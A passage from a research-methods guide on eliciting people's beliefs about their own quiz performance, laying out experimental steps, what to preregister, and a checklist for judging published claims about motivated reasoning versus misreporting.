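1. Before assigning anyone to a group, check that participants understand probabilities and the payment by asking about events with known chances, such as dice rolls. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a test of the binarized rule that uses draws in the UK National Lottery. It also includes tasks in which people choose directly between the lotteries that the rule generates. Someone who picks a poor lottery when no belief is involved has misunderstood the payment, or doesn't care about it.
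2. Tell participants that later tasks will offer further payments, then run the quiz and pay for correct answers. Do not mention the question about the top half yet. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* proves that no accuracy payment for a question about scoring above a fixed cutoff can leave the incentives in such a quiz intact. Surprise works only once, so an experimenter who needs several rounds should ask people what score they expect, which can be paid for without giving them a reason to fail.
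3. Give everyone the questionnaire about their evidence, before they have an estimate to defend.
4. Show the question about the top half and give people a minute to think, with nowhere to enter an answer.
5. Announce the payment and how likely the question is to count, then collect the answer. Every group should have the same privacy and the same expectation of learning their result.
6. Leave questions about how much the quiz matters to them until after the estimate, since such questions could strengthen the motive. Reveal the results last.

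The pause in the fourth step is meant to protect the assumption that people form their beliefs before they learn the stakes, but it can't guarantee this because people can keep thinking once they know what the answer is worth. If people in the high-stakes group take much longer to answer, they may have done so, and the experimenter has less reason to attribute the whole fall to misreporting.

### What to preregister

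Four averages can be subtracted in several ways, so an experimenter who chooses the comparison after seeing the data can find support for almost any explanation. The registration should therefore contain the whole calculation, including the method for computing each part's margin of error. It should also include the result that would count against motivated reasoning, which in this design would be a proxy average no higher than the bystanders' average, from groups large enough to show a difference.

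Researchers should also register their exclusion rules in advance. Benoît and colleagues announced beforehand that they would exclude the weakest students on the digit task from both groups, although only the new method gave those students the wrong incentives. Excluding them only from the new method's group would have left that group with stronger students, on average, than the other. For the proxy group, the rules must also cover people whose two answers do not correspond to any possible belief.

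The experimenter should state the smallest effect the study can detect (Gao's public registration leaves this field empty) and identify any test that is probably too weak. For example, Benoît and colleagues suspected beforehand that they had too few participants to establish that more confident people have a stronger preference for betting on themselves, and their results were mixed.

At this stage, the experimenter should also collect expert forecasts like those that Musolff and Yanay collected. For the quiz, the experts should forecast each group's average as well as the overall gap.

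### A checklist for published claims

- Where does the benchmark come from? An honest person may know something about herself that the researcher doesn't.
- Did anyone without a stake see the same evidence? If so, compare the answers.
- What did a false answer cost, in cents? If the cost was trivial, paying for accuracy did little to prevent exaggeration.
- Did the researchers vary the stakes, and could they have detected a plausible change? "No significant effect" in a group of 100 is weak evidence of sincerity.
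- How much more would money have to be worth in the favoured state to explain the gap, and is that believable?
- Who would learn the answer? Respondents may want to impress the researcher or influence the published result.
- If the researchers strengthened the motive, did they also make the flattering answer more pleasant to give?
- Did people act on the belief at some cost to themselves, or only state a number?
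- Did they understand the task, and does the result hold without those who didn't?
- Did the researchers measure motivated reasoning directly, or give that name to whatever their other tests left unexplained?
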